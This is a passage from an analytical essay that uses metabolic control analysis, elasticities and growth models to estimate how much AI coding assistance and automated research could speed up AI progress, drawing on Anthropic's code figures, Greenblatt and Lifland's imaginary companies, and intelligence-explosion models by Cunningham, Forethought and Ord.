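This is surprising, given how much σ mattered for large changes in the previous section. But Anthropic counted the code that people produced, which depends both on how fast they code and on how much of their time they spend on it. Kwa assumes that researchers divide their time in whatever way gets the most research done:

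| σ between code and other work | Coding speed needed for eight times the code | Share of time spent coding | Output per researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 times | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 |

When σ is low, extra code helps little without more of everything else, so researchers spend less time coding. They would produce eight times the code only if coding had become extremely fast, which would free a lot of time for other work. When σ is high, they spend nearly all their time coding, so a much smaller speedup is enough to produce that much code. The two effects on research output almost cancel.

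They cancel this well only when code output has grown by a particular amount. Write *M* for the increase in code, β for coding's original share of time and *U* for output per researcher. Near σ = 1, Kwa's approximation for the change in *U* is

$$\Delta \ln U \approx \beta(1-\beta)\left[\frac{(\ln M)^2}{2} - \ln M\right](\sigma - 1)$$

The square bracket is zero when ln *M* is 2, which makes *M* about 7.4. Anthropic's figure happened to be close to that.

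The same reasoning gives a lower limit for σ. If every piece of research needed a fixed amount of code, σ would be zero. Even if researchers then spent no time coding, they could do at most twice as much of everything else. They would need at most twice as much code, but they merged eight times as much. Kwa thinks coding is less than 23 times as fast as before and still takes more than 17% of people's time, so σ should be at least 0.5.

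If Kwa is right, coding and the rest of a researcher's work don't have to be combined in fixed proportions. That is evidence against a single bottleneck within a researcher's work, but it doesn't show whether researchers can make up for a shortage of chips. The evidence also depends on the new code being useful for research, since people can write any amount of code that isn't.

### Long-winded and barely useful code

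Anthropic says that eightfold almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. One reason is that AI may use more lines of code to do the same job. In METR's randomised trial in early 2025, ten software developers wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. Kwa's rough central estimate is 1.83, which would reduce the eightfold increase to 4.4-fold and output per researcher to about 2.1.

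Kwa doubts the effect is much larger than a factor of two. Code per person at Anthropic was 2.5 times its old level at the end of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. AI already wrote most of the code at the start of this period, and the newer models didn't seem much wordier than the older ones, so most of the later growth should be real.

People also use AI to write code that they would never have bothered to write by hand. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool that draws a diagram of a project's tasks, and a complete rewrite of a project's statistics for one quick check. Such code may be worth only 5% to 20% as much as ordinary code, but it is unlikely to be worth nothing. If AI makes someone 25 times as fast at a task and they then choose to do it, work that would have taken an hour by hand should be worth at least a twenty-fifth of an hour of their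 usual coding.

That argument, like the table above, relies on researchers using their time well. They may instead code with AI because they enjoy it. Developers in METR's trial believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had actually made them about 20% slower, although they had less experience with the tools than Anthropic's staff have now.

AI probably helps more with low-stakes code than with high-stakes code, where mistakes matter more. Kwa modelled this difference. In one version, each kind took half of the coding time before AI, and AI makes low-stakes code 23 times as fast to write but high-stakes code only 2.8 times as fast. Output per researcher then rises to 2.5 times its old level, and it stays between 2.3 and 2.7 times across the range of splits that Kwa finds plausible.

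Kwa settles on about 2.5, and thinks these problems would need to have very large effects to bring the figure below 2. The figure could also be higher, because the calculation counts only AI's help with code. If AI made the rest of research just 1.3 times as fast, output per researcher would rise from 2.83 to 3.22.

### Forty-five times the code

The code figures have grown quickly since then. Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, and LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) reports, based on the filing, that Claude now writes 90% of its own code. "Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September..." (Infobae, October 2026) reports another figure from the filing: each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024.

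Kwa's method gives a much less certain answer for 45 than for 8:

| σ between code and other work | Coding speed needed | Output per researcher | Overall AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 550 times | 3.7 | 1.7 |
| 1 | 45 times | 6.7 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 23 times | 12.2 | 3.0 |

The cancellation that kept the earlier estimate so stable no longer occurs, because 45 is far from 7.4. A forecaster who concluded from Kwa's analysis that σ doesn't matter would be badly wrong in this case.

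The new figure is also harder to believe as a measure of useful code. It rose by a factor of 1.4 between the first and second quarters, and then by a factor of 5.6 in a single quarter. Anthropic may have counted differently, since "contributed" code could include more than merged code. Or agents may be producing a lot of code that people barely look at. If only 8 of every 45 lines were worth as much as a line from 2024 and the rest were worthless, researchers' output would be no higher than in the second quarter. Lines of code may have stopped being a usable measure of research around the time of this jump.

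### Anthropic's fourfold uplift

Anthropic's estimate of how much AI was speeding up its progress was much lower than Kwa's. In the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic said that technical staff put their productivity at about four times what it would be without AI. Yet it estimated that overall progress was less than twice as fast, partly because promising ideas still need testing at scale, which takes compute. It said the productivity uplift would have to be "roughly an order of magnitude larger" to double the pace of progress by itself.

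Anthropic uses the doubling as a threshold for dangerous acceleration in its risk assessments. The company is a long way from that threshold if a doubling needs a fortyfold uplift, but it may be close if a fivefold uplift is enough.

In the Redwood Research essay, Greenblatt argues that doubling the pace of progress would take about a fivefold speedup. With the same exponent and weights as in the calculation above, making all staff four times as fast would make progress about 1.75 times as fast, and doubling it would take a factor of about 5.3. As Greenblatt understands it, the factor is around 8 in a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Anthropic's figure of 40 is far outside this range, and the company hasn't published the calculation behind it.

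Anthropic's claim does imply a control coefficient for labour, which one can work out. If an uplift of 40 doubles progress and the coefficient stays constant, as in the Cobb-Douglas form,

$$40^{C} = 2, \qquad C = \frac{\ln 2}{\ln 40} \approx 0.19$$

In the formula for a chain, where a step loses control as it speeds up,

$$\frac{1}{1 - C\left(1 - \frac{1}{40}\right)} = 2, \qquad C \approx 0.51$$

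Greenblatt's figures give labour a coefficient of 0.37 for overall progress, which lies between the two. So the same claim could mean that labour has half as much control as Greenblatt thinks, or somewhat more than Greenblatt thinks. Today's fourfold uplift would make progress 1.3 times as fast in the first case and 1.6 times as fast in the second. In the second case, progress could be at most 2.05 times as fast however quickly researchers worked, which would barely pass Anthropic's threshold.

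Anthropic and Greenblatt could also agree completely about how much control labour has today. If Greenblatt's weights are right but σ between labour and compute is 0.55 instead of 1, a fortyfold uplift would double overall progress, as Anthropic said, and a fourfold uplift would make progress 1.5 times as fast instead of 1.75 times. They would then disagree only slightly about the present, but by a factor of nearly eight about the uplift needed to reach the threshold. A σ of 0.55 is well within the range economists find for other industries, though below what Davidson expects for AI research.

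The estimates may also differ in timing. Greenblatt's figures describe the pace of progress at one moment and don't account for improvements getting harder to find. Anthropic considered whether it would make two years of progress in one year, and explicitly allowed for diminishing returns. Sustaining a doubled pace for a year takes more labour than reaching it for a day.

### What "four times as productive" might mean

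Greenblatt also complains that nobody outside Anthropic could tell what the survey had measured. If the fourfold figure was a serial labour acceleration, Greenblatt would expect AI to take over most research years sooner than previously expected. In the spring, Greenblatt guessed that AI helped only as much as making staff 1.55 times as fast, which would make overall progress 1.2 times as fast.

The same facts can give very different speedups depending on how the question is worded. In Kwa's simplest case, coding is eight times as fast, other work is no faster, and researchers still spend half their time on each. Last week's work would have taken 0.5 × 8 + 0.5, or 4.5, times as long without AI. A typical week's work from before AI would go 1/(0.5/8 + 0.5), or about 1.8, times as fast with AI. Research output actually rises to 2.8 times its earlier level.

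Answers to the first question are the highest because people now do more of the work that AI makes easy, and would choose different work without it. Anthropic later published some details of a March 2026 poll of 130 people on its research teams. The poll asked about the kinds of projects they would have been doing with or without AI, which should remove some of this exaggeration. The median answer was about 4, but Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

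Measuring progress directly might avoid the problem, and Anthropic has tried it. It combined hundreds of tests into a single capability score and found that its models had recently improved between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where it divided the trend. AI might not have caused the speedup, though. Anthropic interviewed the people behind the advances it could identify, and they said AI had not helped much. It has not published the details, so outsiders can't check this.

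Anthropic also pointed out that any help from AI must have come from models older than Mythos Preview. Greenblatt draws the opposite conclusion from this, because if weaker models had already sped up progress substantially, a stronger one should speed it up more.

### Some tasks speed up much more than others

A single uplift figure leaves out large differences between tasks. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that from August to mid-October its agents, working without human help, completed 79% of research tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for running and serving models (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task*, 2026).

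Agents succeeded less often on longer tasks. In October, they completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. Some of the increase could come from better delegation instead of better agents, because researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over.

The effect on research depends on how much of the staff's time each task takes. Suppose that staff spend 10% of their time watching training runs, 30% writing serving code and 60% on work that AI can't do. When an agent succeeds, it saves all the time the task would have taken, and when it fails, it saves none. (This flatters the agents, because somebody has to check their work and clear up after failures.) The staff then work

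$$\frac{1}{0.1 \times 0.21 + 0.3 \times 0.75 + 0.6} \approx 1.18$$

times as fast as without agents. Perfecting the agents at watching training runs would raise this only to 1.21. Raising their success at serving code from 25% to 50% would raise it to 1.30, even though they would still fail half the time.

For small improvements, the total effect of a new model is a sum of response coefficients, like the effect of a nutrient that acts on several enzymes. With the agents as they are, watching training runs takes up 2.5% of the staff's remaining time, serving code 27% and the other work 71%. A new model that made these 10%, 5% and 1% faster would speed up the staff by

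$$0.025 \times 10\% + 0.27 \times 5\% + 0.71 \times 1\% \approx 2.3\%$$

The 1% gain on the other work contributes almost three times as much as the 10% gain on watching training runs. A company that looked only at success rates could easily choose the wrong skill to improve.

The same OpenAI report contains a more direct measure of what all this adds up to. In a hypothetical question, the median researcher would give up 30% of the team's compute, or 40% of its headcount, to keep the latest coding agents. If both losses would hurt equally, and control coefficients stay constant over changes of this size,

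$$0.7^{\,C_{\text{compute}}} = 0.6^{\,C_{\text{staff}}}$$

Compute must then have about 1.4 times as much control as headcount. If the two coefficients add up to one, compute's is 0.59 and headcount's is 0.41. Epoch AI's estimate from spending gave compute twice as much control as staff, so the two methods roughly agree.

The researchers valued the agents as much as 30% of their compute. Losing that much compute would slow research to 81% of its present speed, so by that valuation the agents would make research about 1.2 times as fast, well below the 1.77 that Kwa calculated for Anthropic from lines of code. The researchers may have assumed they could keep older agents, which would make the latest ones look less valuable. They were also answering for their own teams. But people may judge a tool's value more soberly when they consider what they would give up for it than when they simply estimate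 how productive it makes them.

### Three imaginary companies

All of these figures are for fairly modest changes. To judge what much larger ones would do, Greenblatt and Lifland, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, compare three imaginary companies that use the same total amount of chip time:

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
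| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | like the median at a frontier AI company | like a frontier company that hired quickly | like the world's best 100 |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total chip time | 10 million chip-years | 10 million chip-years | 10 million chip-years |

NormalCorp resembles a frontier AI company in the near future. AutomatedCorp represents the same company after AI has taken over its research. In reality, that company would have one year and 10 million chips. But its AI researchers would think 50 times as fast as people, so a year would feel like 50 years to them and the chips would seem 50 times slower.

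Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match what SlowCorp achieves in its week. Few people would expect a small group of average researchers to accomplish much in a week, however many chips they had. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is at least as large as the step from SlowCorp to NormalCorp, so anyone who thinks the first step speeds up progress tenfold should expect a similar speedup from the second. Greenblatt's best guess for the second step is 20 times.

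Greenblatt and Lifland allow for duplicated work by treating the fivefold difference in staff between the first two companies as worth about as much as the fiftyfold difference between the last two. With that allowance, AutomatedCorp has roughly 160 times NormalCorp's effective labour, before counting the higher quality of its researchers. Under Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55, its research would be 16 times as fast, though Greenblatt trusts the formula only for increases of less than 30-fold.

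The conclusion depends on symmetry, which fails when σ is below 1. With σ at 0.5 and labour's coefficient at 0.55, SlowCorp would do research 85 times slower than NormalCorp, but AutomatedCorp would be only 2.2 times as fast. Greenblatt and Lifland give the similar example of a wheat farm, which would grow very little with a hundredth of its usual water but wouldn't grow much more than usual with a hundred times as much.

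They doubt that AI research works like this, because the compute available for it has grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012 without either input becoming useless. They also imagine aliens who think 50 times more slowly than people but have the same number of chips. Today's human companies would look like AutomatedCorp to the aliens, who could use the same reasoning to conclude that faster thinking wouldn't help. The aliens would be wrong, so humans need a specific reason to believe that the gains run out just above the human level.

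Real companies' budgets may show how our situation differs from the slow aliens'. If σ were well below 1, the aliens' companies would have far more chips than they could use and little reason to buy more. Human companies spend heavily on both chips and staff, as we would expect near the point where either can hold the other back. Humans and the aliens would therefore see different evidence, although this doesn't prove that σ is below 1.

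### Objections to the symmetry

Readers raised other objections in the comments on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*. One asked what anybody would do with the 625,000 chips SlowCorp would have for each researcher. Today's methods suit today's ratio of people to chips. If companies had always had so many chips and so few people, they would have automated much more of their experimental work and designed training runs that finish in a day. Some of SlowCorp's trouble therefore comes from the sudden change in that ratio, and judging by its slowness would overstate how much labour matters.

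AutomatedCorp would also have to adapt to an unfamiliar ratio, but it would have 50 years of thinking time to do so. The fair comparison is therefore with a SlowCorp that had developed under its own conditions. The commenter tried to imagine such a company and couldn't guess how fast it would be. That uncertainty seems right, and it makes the original intuition much weaker.

Another commenter pointed out that the growth of compute since 2012 isn't evidence against the near-frontier hypothesis, that the scarce input is experiments close to the size of the largest training runs. Researchers could hardly have invented today's reasoning models by experimenting on models like GPT-2, because those were too weak to show whether the methods worked.

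Greenblatt answered that a company could build a smaller model so that it could run many experiments near that model's full size. It might use about 1,000 times less training compute, a loss Greenblatt equates to a little over four years of algorithmic progress. If research on the smaller model went 20 times as fast, the company would make up four years in less than three months. But if some important methods work only at the larger size, research on the smaller model would not find them.

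Some commenters worried about duplicated work. Greenblatt replied that AutomatedCorp would keep most of its advantage even if having 50 times as many workers were worth only a fivefold gain in speed, because each worker also thinks 50 times as fast.

The thought experiment is most useful for finding out what somebody believes. A person who expects SlowCorp to be much slower than NormalCorp, but AutomatedCorp to be barely faster, must think that control shifts from labour to other inputs almost as soon as labour rises above today's level. That is a claim about σ, which the company could test by varying its inputs.

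### How to read a forecast

Suppose a forecaster predicts that AI will make researchers ten times as productive next year and that AI progress will therefore be ten times as fast.

The value of a tenfold increase depends on which input it applies to. Doing every kind of work ten times faster is worth far more than having ten times the staff, and either is worth much more than ten times the code. Greenblatt also warns against treating a claim that AI does 90% of the work as a tenfold speed-up. People may spend much of their time learning enough about a problem to instruct the AI, and a count of the AI's work would leave that time out.

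Each coefficient applies only to a specific input and a specific result. If all staff worked ten times as fast, then by Greenblatt's figures research on algorithms would be 3.5 times as fast, but overall progress would be only 2.7 times as fast.

Those figures assume a σ of 1, which matters for a tenfold change. With a σ of 0.5, research would go only twice as fast and overall progress 1.7 times as fast. For a change of 10% or 20%, the reader could ignore σ and multiply the change by the coefficient.

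The forecast may also leave out whatever else is growing. Kwa notes that compute is tripling every year, and it makes a large difference whether labour grows alone or together with it:

| Change | Research speed if σ = 0.5 | Research speed if σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times the labour | 1.98 | 3.55 |
| 3 times the compute | 1.43 | 1.64 |
| Both | 4.88 | 5.82 |

Raising both inputs speeds up progress more than raising either one, and when σ is 0.5 the joint effect is much larger than the separate effects multiplied together, because extra chips relieve the shortage that had kept the extra labour from being useful. Extra chips also make the dispute over σ less important. With ten times the labour alone, the higher estimate of the speedup is 1.8 times the lower one, but with three times the compute as well, it is only 1.2 times. A forecaster who is unsure about σ should therefore take particular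 care to estimate the supply of chips accurately.

AI would account for only part of such an increase, however. Companies were already buying more chips every year, and today's pace of progress depends partly on that growth, since improvements keep getting harder to find. Kwa considers a company whose compute grows eightfold in two years while AI makes its researchers 3.5 times as productive. Its research effort would be about five times today's, but AI labour would account for only a factor of two. At that point, Anthropic's threshold would only just be met if it were applied to research on algorithms and counted only AI's contribution.

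## What changes when better AI speeds up the steps that produce it?

In every calculation so far, someone outside the process, such as a biologist adding an enzyme or a company buying chips, changed one input while the others stayed constant. But better AI models speed up the research that produces their successors, so the inputs keep changing and there is no steady state for a control coefficient to describe.

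Biologists faced a milder version of this problem because cells make their own enzymes, and how much of each one they make often depends on what the pathway is producing.

### Cells that make their own enzymes

Hierarchical control analysis, which Westerhoff and coworkers developed, includes the reactions that build enzymes and break them down. He, Fromion and Westerhoff (2013), in *(Im)Perfect robustness and adaptation of metabolic networks*, explain how to add them to the ordinary theory. A substance X can change the speed of a step directly, by acting on the enzyme, or indirectly, by changing how much enzyme the cell makes. The overall elasticity adds the two effects:

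$$\varepsilon^{*} = \varepsilon_{\text{direct}} + \varepsilon_{E} \times c \times \varepsilon_{\text{synthesis}}$$

The factors in the last product, read from right to left, describe how 1% more X changes the rate at which the cell builds the enzyme, how that rate changes the amount of enzyme, and how that amount changes the speed of the step.

In the earlier two-enzyme example, supply had an elasticity of −0.25 and a control coefficient of 0.75, while demand had an elasticity of 0.75 and a control coefficient of 0.25. Suppose that 1% more X also makes the cell build the supply enzyme 2% more slowly. If the enzyme breaks down in proportion to its amount, the amount eventually falls by 2%, which lowers supply by 2%. The overall elasticity of supply is then −0.25 − 2, or −2.25. By the connectivity theorem, supply now has a control coefficient of 0.25 and demand has one of 0.75, the same as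 when X inhibited the enzyme directly.

But this time the shift is slow. Supply has three quarters of the control until the cell has adjusted its enzymes, and one quarter afterwards, so the same step has a short-run and a long-run coefficient. An AI company has both too. A month-long trial of extra chips would miss any change in staffing or tools that the chips eventually led to.

He and colleagues apply the method to ATP, which turns into ADP when a cell uses its energy. A build-up of ADP makes the cell produce more of the enzyme that recharges it. If half of the combined pool of ATP and ADP is ATP and the amount of enzyme is fixed, demand for ATP has a control coefficient of 0.5. If the cell can make more enzyme, and the enzyme breaks down in proportion to its amount, the coefficient is 0.67. If the enzyme breaks down at a constant rate regardless of its amount, the coefficient is 1 and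 demand has all the control, because the cell keeps adding enzyme until ADP is back at exactly its old level. He and colleagues think this last case is rare in steadily growing cells.

Forecasters can borrow the distinction between short-run and long-run control, and the method of folding a slow loop into a single elasticity. But in these examples the feedback opposes the change, and the cell settles into a new steady state. In AI research the feedback reinforces the change. Putting reinforcing feedback into the same formula shows where the theory stops working. When the supply enzyme becomes 1% more active, the percentage change in X is

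$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon_{\text{demand}} - \varepsilon^{*}_{\text{supply}}}$$

With elasticities of 0.75 for demand and −0.25 for supply, X rises by 1%. If more X instead led the cell to make more of the supply enzyme, and the overall elasticity of supply were +0.5, X would rise by 4%. At +0.7 it would rise by 20%, and at +0.75 the cell would have no steady state to return to. The formula gives the point at which X no longer settles at a steady state, but not what happens afterwards, which economists' growth models can describe.

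### Two sums that have to do with one

Cunningham and colleagues model AI progress with stocks and flows. A stock is a quantity that accumulates, such as algorithmic efficiency, *A*. A flow is the rate at which a stock changes, here the monthly improvement in algorithms, written *Ȧ*. Chips and human staff are outside inputs, which the basic model holds fixed.

Two loops lead from the stock back to its own flow. In one, existing algorithms affect how hard the next improvement is to find. In the other, which they call the core feedback loop, better algorithms raise the capabilities of AI models, *C*, and more capable models find improvements faster. The strength of a loop is the product of the elasticities along it, and the total strength is the sum over all loops:

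$$\mathcal{E} = \varepsilon_{\dot{A},A} + \varepsilon_{\dot{A},C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A}$$

If the total is above one, making the stock of algorithms 1% better increases its monthly improvement by more than 1%, so its percentage growth rate rises and the acceleration sustains itself. If the total is exactly one, growth is exponential. Below one, the percentage growth rate falls unless somebody adds staff or chips.

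Suppose the first loop has a strength of 0.4. In the core loop, 1% better algorithms raise capabilities by 2%, and 1% better capabilities speed up discovery by 0.2%, so its strength is 2 × 0.2, or also 0.4. The two strengths add up to 0.8, so the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency falls by 13% each time efficiency doubles. If 1% better capabilities sped up discovery by 0.35% instead, the total would be 1.1, and the growth rate would rise by 7% with each doubling.

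The loop strengths measure the effects that one stock has on its own growth, and their sum can take any value. It is easy to confuse this sum with the one in the summation theorem, where control coefficients measure the effects of different inputs on one flow and, with constant returns, always add up to one. A company could know every control coefficient exactly and still not know whether its progress would accelerate.

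### Fifteen percent per point

To put numbers into the model, Cunningham and colleagues rewrite the condition as a product of three terms:

$$\frac{\lambda}{\beta} \times \varepsilon_{R,C} \times \varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

The first is the return to research, the ratio of λ to β, which they estimate from past progress to be about one. The last is the effect of better algorithms on capabilities, which they measure with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks. The index rises by about 6.5 points when training compute grows by a factor of 2.7, or about 4.5 points when compute doubles. They assume better algorithms help as much as extra compute.

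The middle term is how much research effort, *R*, increases when AI models gain one point on the index. Acceleration sustains itself if the better models alone raise research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%, per point. A one-point gain takes algorithms that are about 15% more efficient, and further improvements are then harder to find, so research effort must also rise by about 15% to keep progress at the same pace.

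Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching from one to the other would have to raise Anthropic's research effort by 15%. Nobody has measured this directly. As a rough substitute, Cunningham and colleagues use the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, and Opus 4.8. They assume that AI gave little help at the start and made research four times as productive by the end, as Anthropic's staff reported. Spread over 16 points,

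$$4^{1/16} \approx 1.09$$

which is about 9% per point.

They point out that the true figure is probably lower, because labour is only part of research, but they don't calculate how much lower. The control coefficients make this possible. If the fourfold gain applies only to labour, and labour has Greenblatt's coefficient of 0.55, research effort rises by a factor of 4 to the power of 0.55, or 2.14:

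| What became four times as productive | Research effort after 16 points | Gain per point | Strength relative to the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of research | 4.0 | 9% | 0.56 |
| Labour, with σ = 1 | 2.1 | 5% | 0.31 |
| Labour, with σ = 0.5 | 1.7 | 3% | 0.22 |

In the middle row, the loop has less than a third of the strength required to reach the threshold. At that coefficient, staff would have had to become about 88 times as productive over the 16 points to reach it.

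But the average may hide a recent increase. If the whole fourfold gain came in the last eight points, the figures in the first two rows would be 19% per point, which is above the threshold, and 10% per point, which is still below it. The staff survey also accompanied a different model, Mythos Preview, so dividing by 16 points may be wrong.

The threshold is at least as uncertain as the estimate. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates of algorithmic progress that range from 1.5-fold a year for small-scale training to tenfold a year for all methods together. With tenfold progress and research effort still tripling every year, the return to research would be 2.1 and the threshold only 7%. With 2.5-fold progress, their figure for training at the largest scales, the threshold would be 18%. The 5% estimate falls short in all of these cases, but applying the full fourfold gain to all of research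 gives 9% per point, which would pass the 7% threshold and miss the 18% one.

### How much control does AI's own labour have?

The middle term can also be estimated from spending. In the version that Cunningham and colleagues suggest, the effect of one index point on research effort is

$$\varepsilon_{R,C} = \gamma \, S_K$$

where *S*ₖ is the share of the research budget that goes on running AI agents. By the cost-share result, it equals the agents' control over research effort. The factor γ measures how much extra inference compute a one-point gain is worth. Older studies imply that it is between 15% and 30%.

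The earlier budget estimate, which relies on an assumed salary, put agents at 16.5% of research spending in October 2026. At that share, one index point would raise research effort by 2.5% to 5%, close to the survey-based estimate despite the entirely different method. If agents took over all of labour's 0.55, the gain would be between 8% and 17%, a range that includes the threshold. At the lower value of γ, the gain would fall just short of the threshold even if agents had all the control over research.

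Shared control therefore neither rules out acceleration nor guarantees it. What matters is how much control belongs to the inputs that AI improves. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, contains a model in which this is easy to see. It starts after AI has taken over all research labour, so that more efficient software means proportionally more labour, while compute for experiments stays fixed. With α as labour's share of the control, the strength of the loop is

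$$r = \frac{\lambda \alpha}{\beta}$$

and progress accelerates if *r* is above one. Forethought's middle estimates are 0.6 for λ, 0.5 for α and 0.25 for β. Doubling β, which makes improvements get harder to find twice as quickly, halves the result:

| Labour's share of control | *r* if β = 0.25 | *r* if β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 2.4 | 1.2 |

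With control split equally, progress accelerates in one column and slows down in the other. The top and bottom rows each show a single bottleneck. If compute is the bottleneck, AI labour can't accelerate progress, but if labour is the bottleneck, automating it has the greatest possible effect.

Labour's share of control can also change while the loop is running. In the first column, that share must be at least 0.42. If the elasticity of substitution is 1, as Forethought assumes, the share stays at 0.5 however much labour grows. If the elasticity is 0.9, the share falls below 0.42 once labour has grown 21-fold. If it is 0.5, the share falls below 0.42 once labour has grown by 40%. A forecaster who measured the loop's strength at the start would get the same result in all three cases.

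### A temporary spurt

Progress can also accelerate for a while and then stop accelerating because AI helps with only part of the problem. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a training method with two necessary parts whose compute costs add up:

$$\frac{1}{A} = \frac{1}{A_1} + \frac{1}{A_2}$$

*A*₁ and *A*₂ are the efficiencies of the two parts, and AI helps researchers improve only the second. The formula is the same as for a metabolic chain, with compute in place of time. The second part's control over efficiency equals its share of the total compute used, so this control shrinks as the part improves.

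To see the spurt in numbers, suppose that the second part starts with 90% of the bill. A 1% gain in overall efficiency makes AI find improvements to it 1.5% faster, and the loop from the second part's own efficiency back to its own improvement has a strength of 0.5. Everything else stays constant:

| Efficiency of the part AI helps with | Its share of the compute bill | Overall efficiency | Growth rate of overall efficiency |
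|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 82% | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 6 | 60% | 4.0 | 2.2 |
| 20 | 31% | 6.9 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 8% | 9.2 | 0.3 |

The growth rate more than doubles and then collapses. Halfway through, the company's records would look like the beginning of an intelligence explosion. But growth peaks while AI is still getting better at improving the second part, because that part no longer accounts for enough of the cost. Overall efficiency can never rise more than tenfold unless somebody also improves the first part.

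A spurt can also end because an algorithm is close to its limit. If the low-level code that runs calculations on a chip already uses half the chip's capacity, nobody can make the code more than twice as efficient.

Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with work whose results are cheap to check, such as making a finished model run faster, and less with designing new model architectures, which are expensive to test. Companies could watch for a coming slowdown by recording which kinds of algorithms their agents improve and how much of the compute bill each kind accounts for.

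They consider a similar split in AI's abilities, in which a model might become very good at optimising algorithms without getting much better at other work. The core loop needs only skill at optimising algorithms, so AI research could accelerate while the rest of the economy changed little.

### Several weak loops

The models so far keep compute fixed. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) presents a model with more feedback, in which discoveries in one research sector make researchers in other sectors more productive, and higher economic output pays for more research.

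Feedback loops that are too weak to sustain acceleration separately may be strong enough together. Suppose that 1% better software makes software improve 0.7% faster and chips improve 0.4% faster, and that 1% better chips make chips improve 0.7% faster and software improve 0.4% faster. Progress in either sector would slow if the other stood still. But if both are 1% better, each improves 1.1% faster (0.7% + 0.4%), so both accelerate. When the links are unequal, growth accelerates if the dominant eigenvalue of the table of elasticities, which measures how strongly the whole network feeds back on itself, is above 1. If 1% better software made chips improve only 0.2% faster, the eigenvalue would fall from 1.1 to 0.98, and growth would eventually slow.

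In one simulation by Davidson and colleagues, automating all software research and only 5% of research in other sectors makes growth infinite within six years. They find that bottlenecks don't prevent this if AI takes over further tasks quickly enough. That finding matches Jones and Tonetti's account of past automation.

The condition about speed is a major one. The loops through the economy are also slow, because companies have to earn or raise money, build factories and data centres, and install the chips. Cunningham and colleagues leave these loops out of their calibration partly because they are slow.

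### The time it takes to go round the loop

No forecaster expects AI capabilities to become infinite. A model that predicts this must stop fitting reality at some point, and Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, asks what has to be true for growth even to head that way. The usual equation raises *A* to a power:

$$\dot{A} = kA^{r}$$

Here *r* is the total loop strength. If *r* is above one, *A* always becomes infinite at a finite date. Ord shows that this result depends on the form of the equation. If the right-hand side is *A* log *A* instead, growth is still faster than exponential, but *A* stays finite at every date.

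Ord also considers the generation time, which is how long one model takes to produce the next. Suppose each generation is ten times as good as the last. If every generation takes six months, AI will be ten billion times as good after five years. If the first takes six months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, any number of generations can fit within a year, and the curve of AI's quality over time becomes vertical. If generation times halve only until they reach a minimum of one month, the curve never becomes vertical. After ten and a half months, AI improves tenfold every month, and the growth rate stops rising.

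Each generation has to go through every step, so the earlier arithmetic for chains applies. If AI can make five of the six months of work almost instantaneous but can't shorten a training run that takes the remaining month, the generation time can fall at most sixfold. The training run starts with a sixth of the control over the generation time and ends with nearly all of it. Such a bottleneck might hardly show in today's data, because it takes up little of the time until the other steps become fast.

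### How much progress could fit into a year?

Forethought tries to estimate the size of the acceleration as well as whether it happens. Its scenario gives a company the same 900-fold increase in mental labour as in Forethought's interviews. Davidson and Houlden drew four numbers at random, many times over, from ranges they thought plausible:

| Quantity | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
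| Strength of the loop, *r* | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of recent AI progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Response to more parallel labour, λα | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

In about 60% of the runs, at least three years of AI progress took place within one year, and in about 20%, at least ten years did. A year of progress here means a year at the recent pace from software and compute together, with half of that progress attributed to software.

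The immediate speed-up matters more to the first result than the feedback does. Three years of overall progress equals six years of software progress, so software has to average six times its earlier pace for a year. The middle estimate starts at eight times the earlier pace. With *r* at 1.2, each doubling of software then takes only about 3% less time than the one before, so the pace rises slowly at first. To make ten years of overall progress in one year, software would have to average 20 times its earlier pace, which requires a larger initial jump, stronger feedback or both.

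The estimate of *r* depends on many judgements. Davidson and Houlden start from 1.4, a figure for image recognition. They double it because better training also makes each AI system more capable, then raise it to 4 to account for improvements made after the main training run. They then lower it to 3 because experiment compute would stop growing, to 1.7 because researchers could no longer get the easy gains that come with each new scale of hardware, and to 1.2 because returns may worsen before full automation arrives. Without the doubling, the same steps end at about 0.6, and progress would slow after the initial jump.

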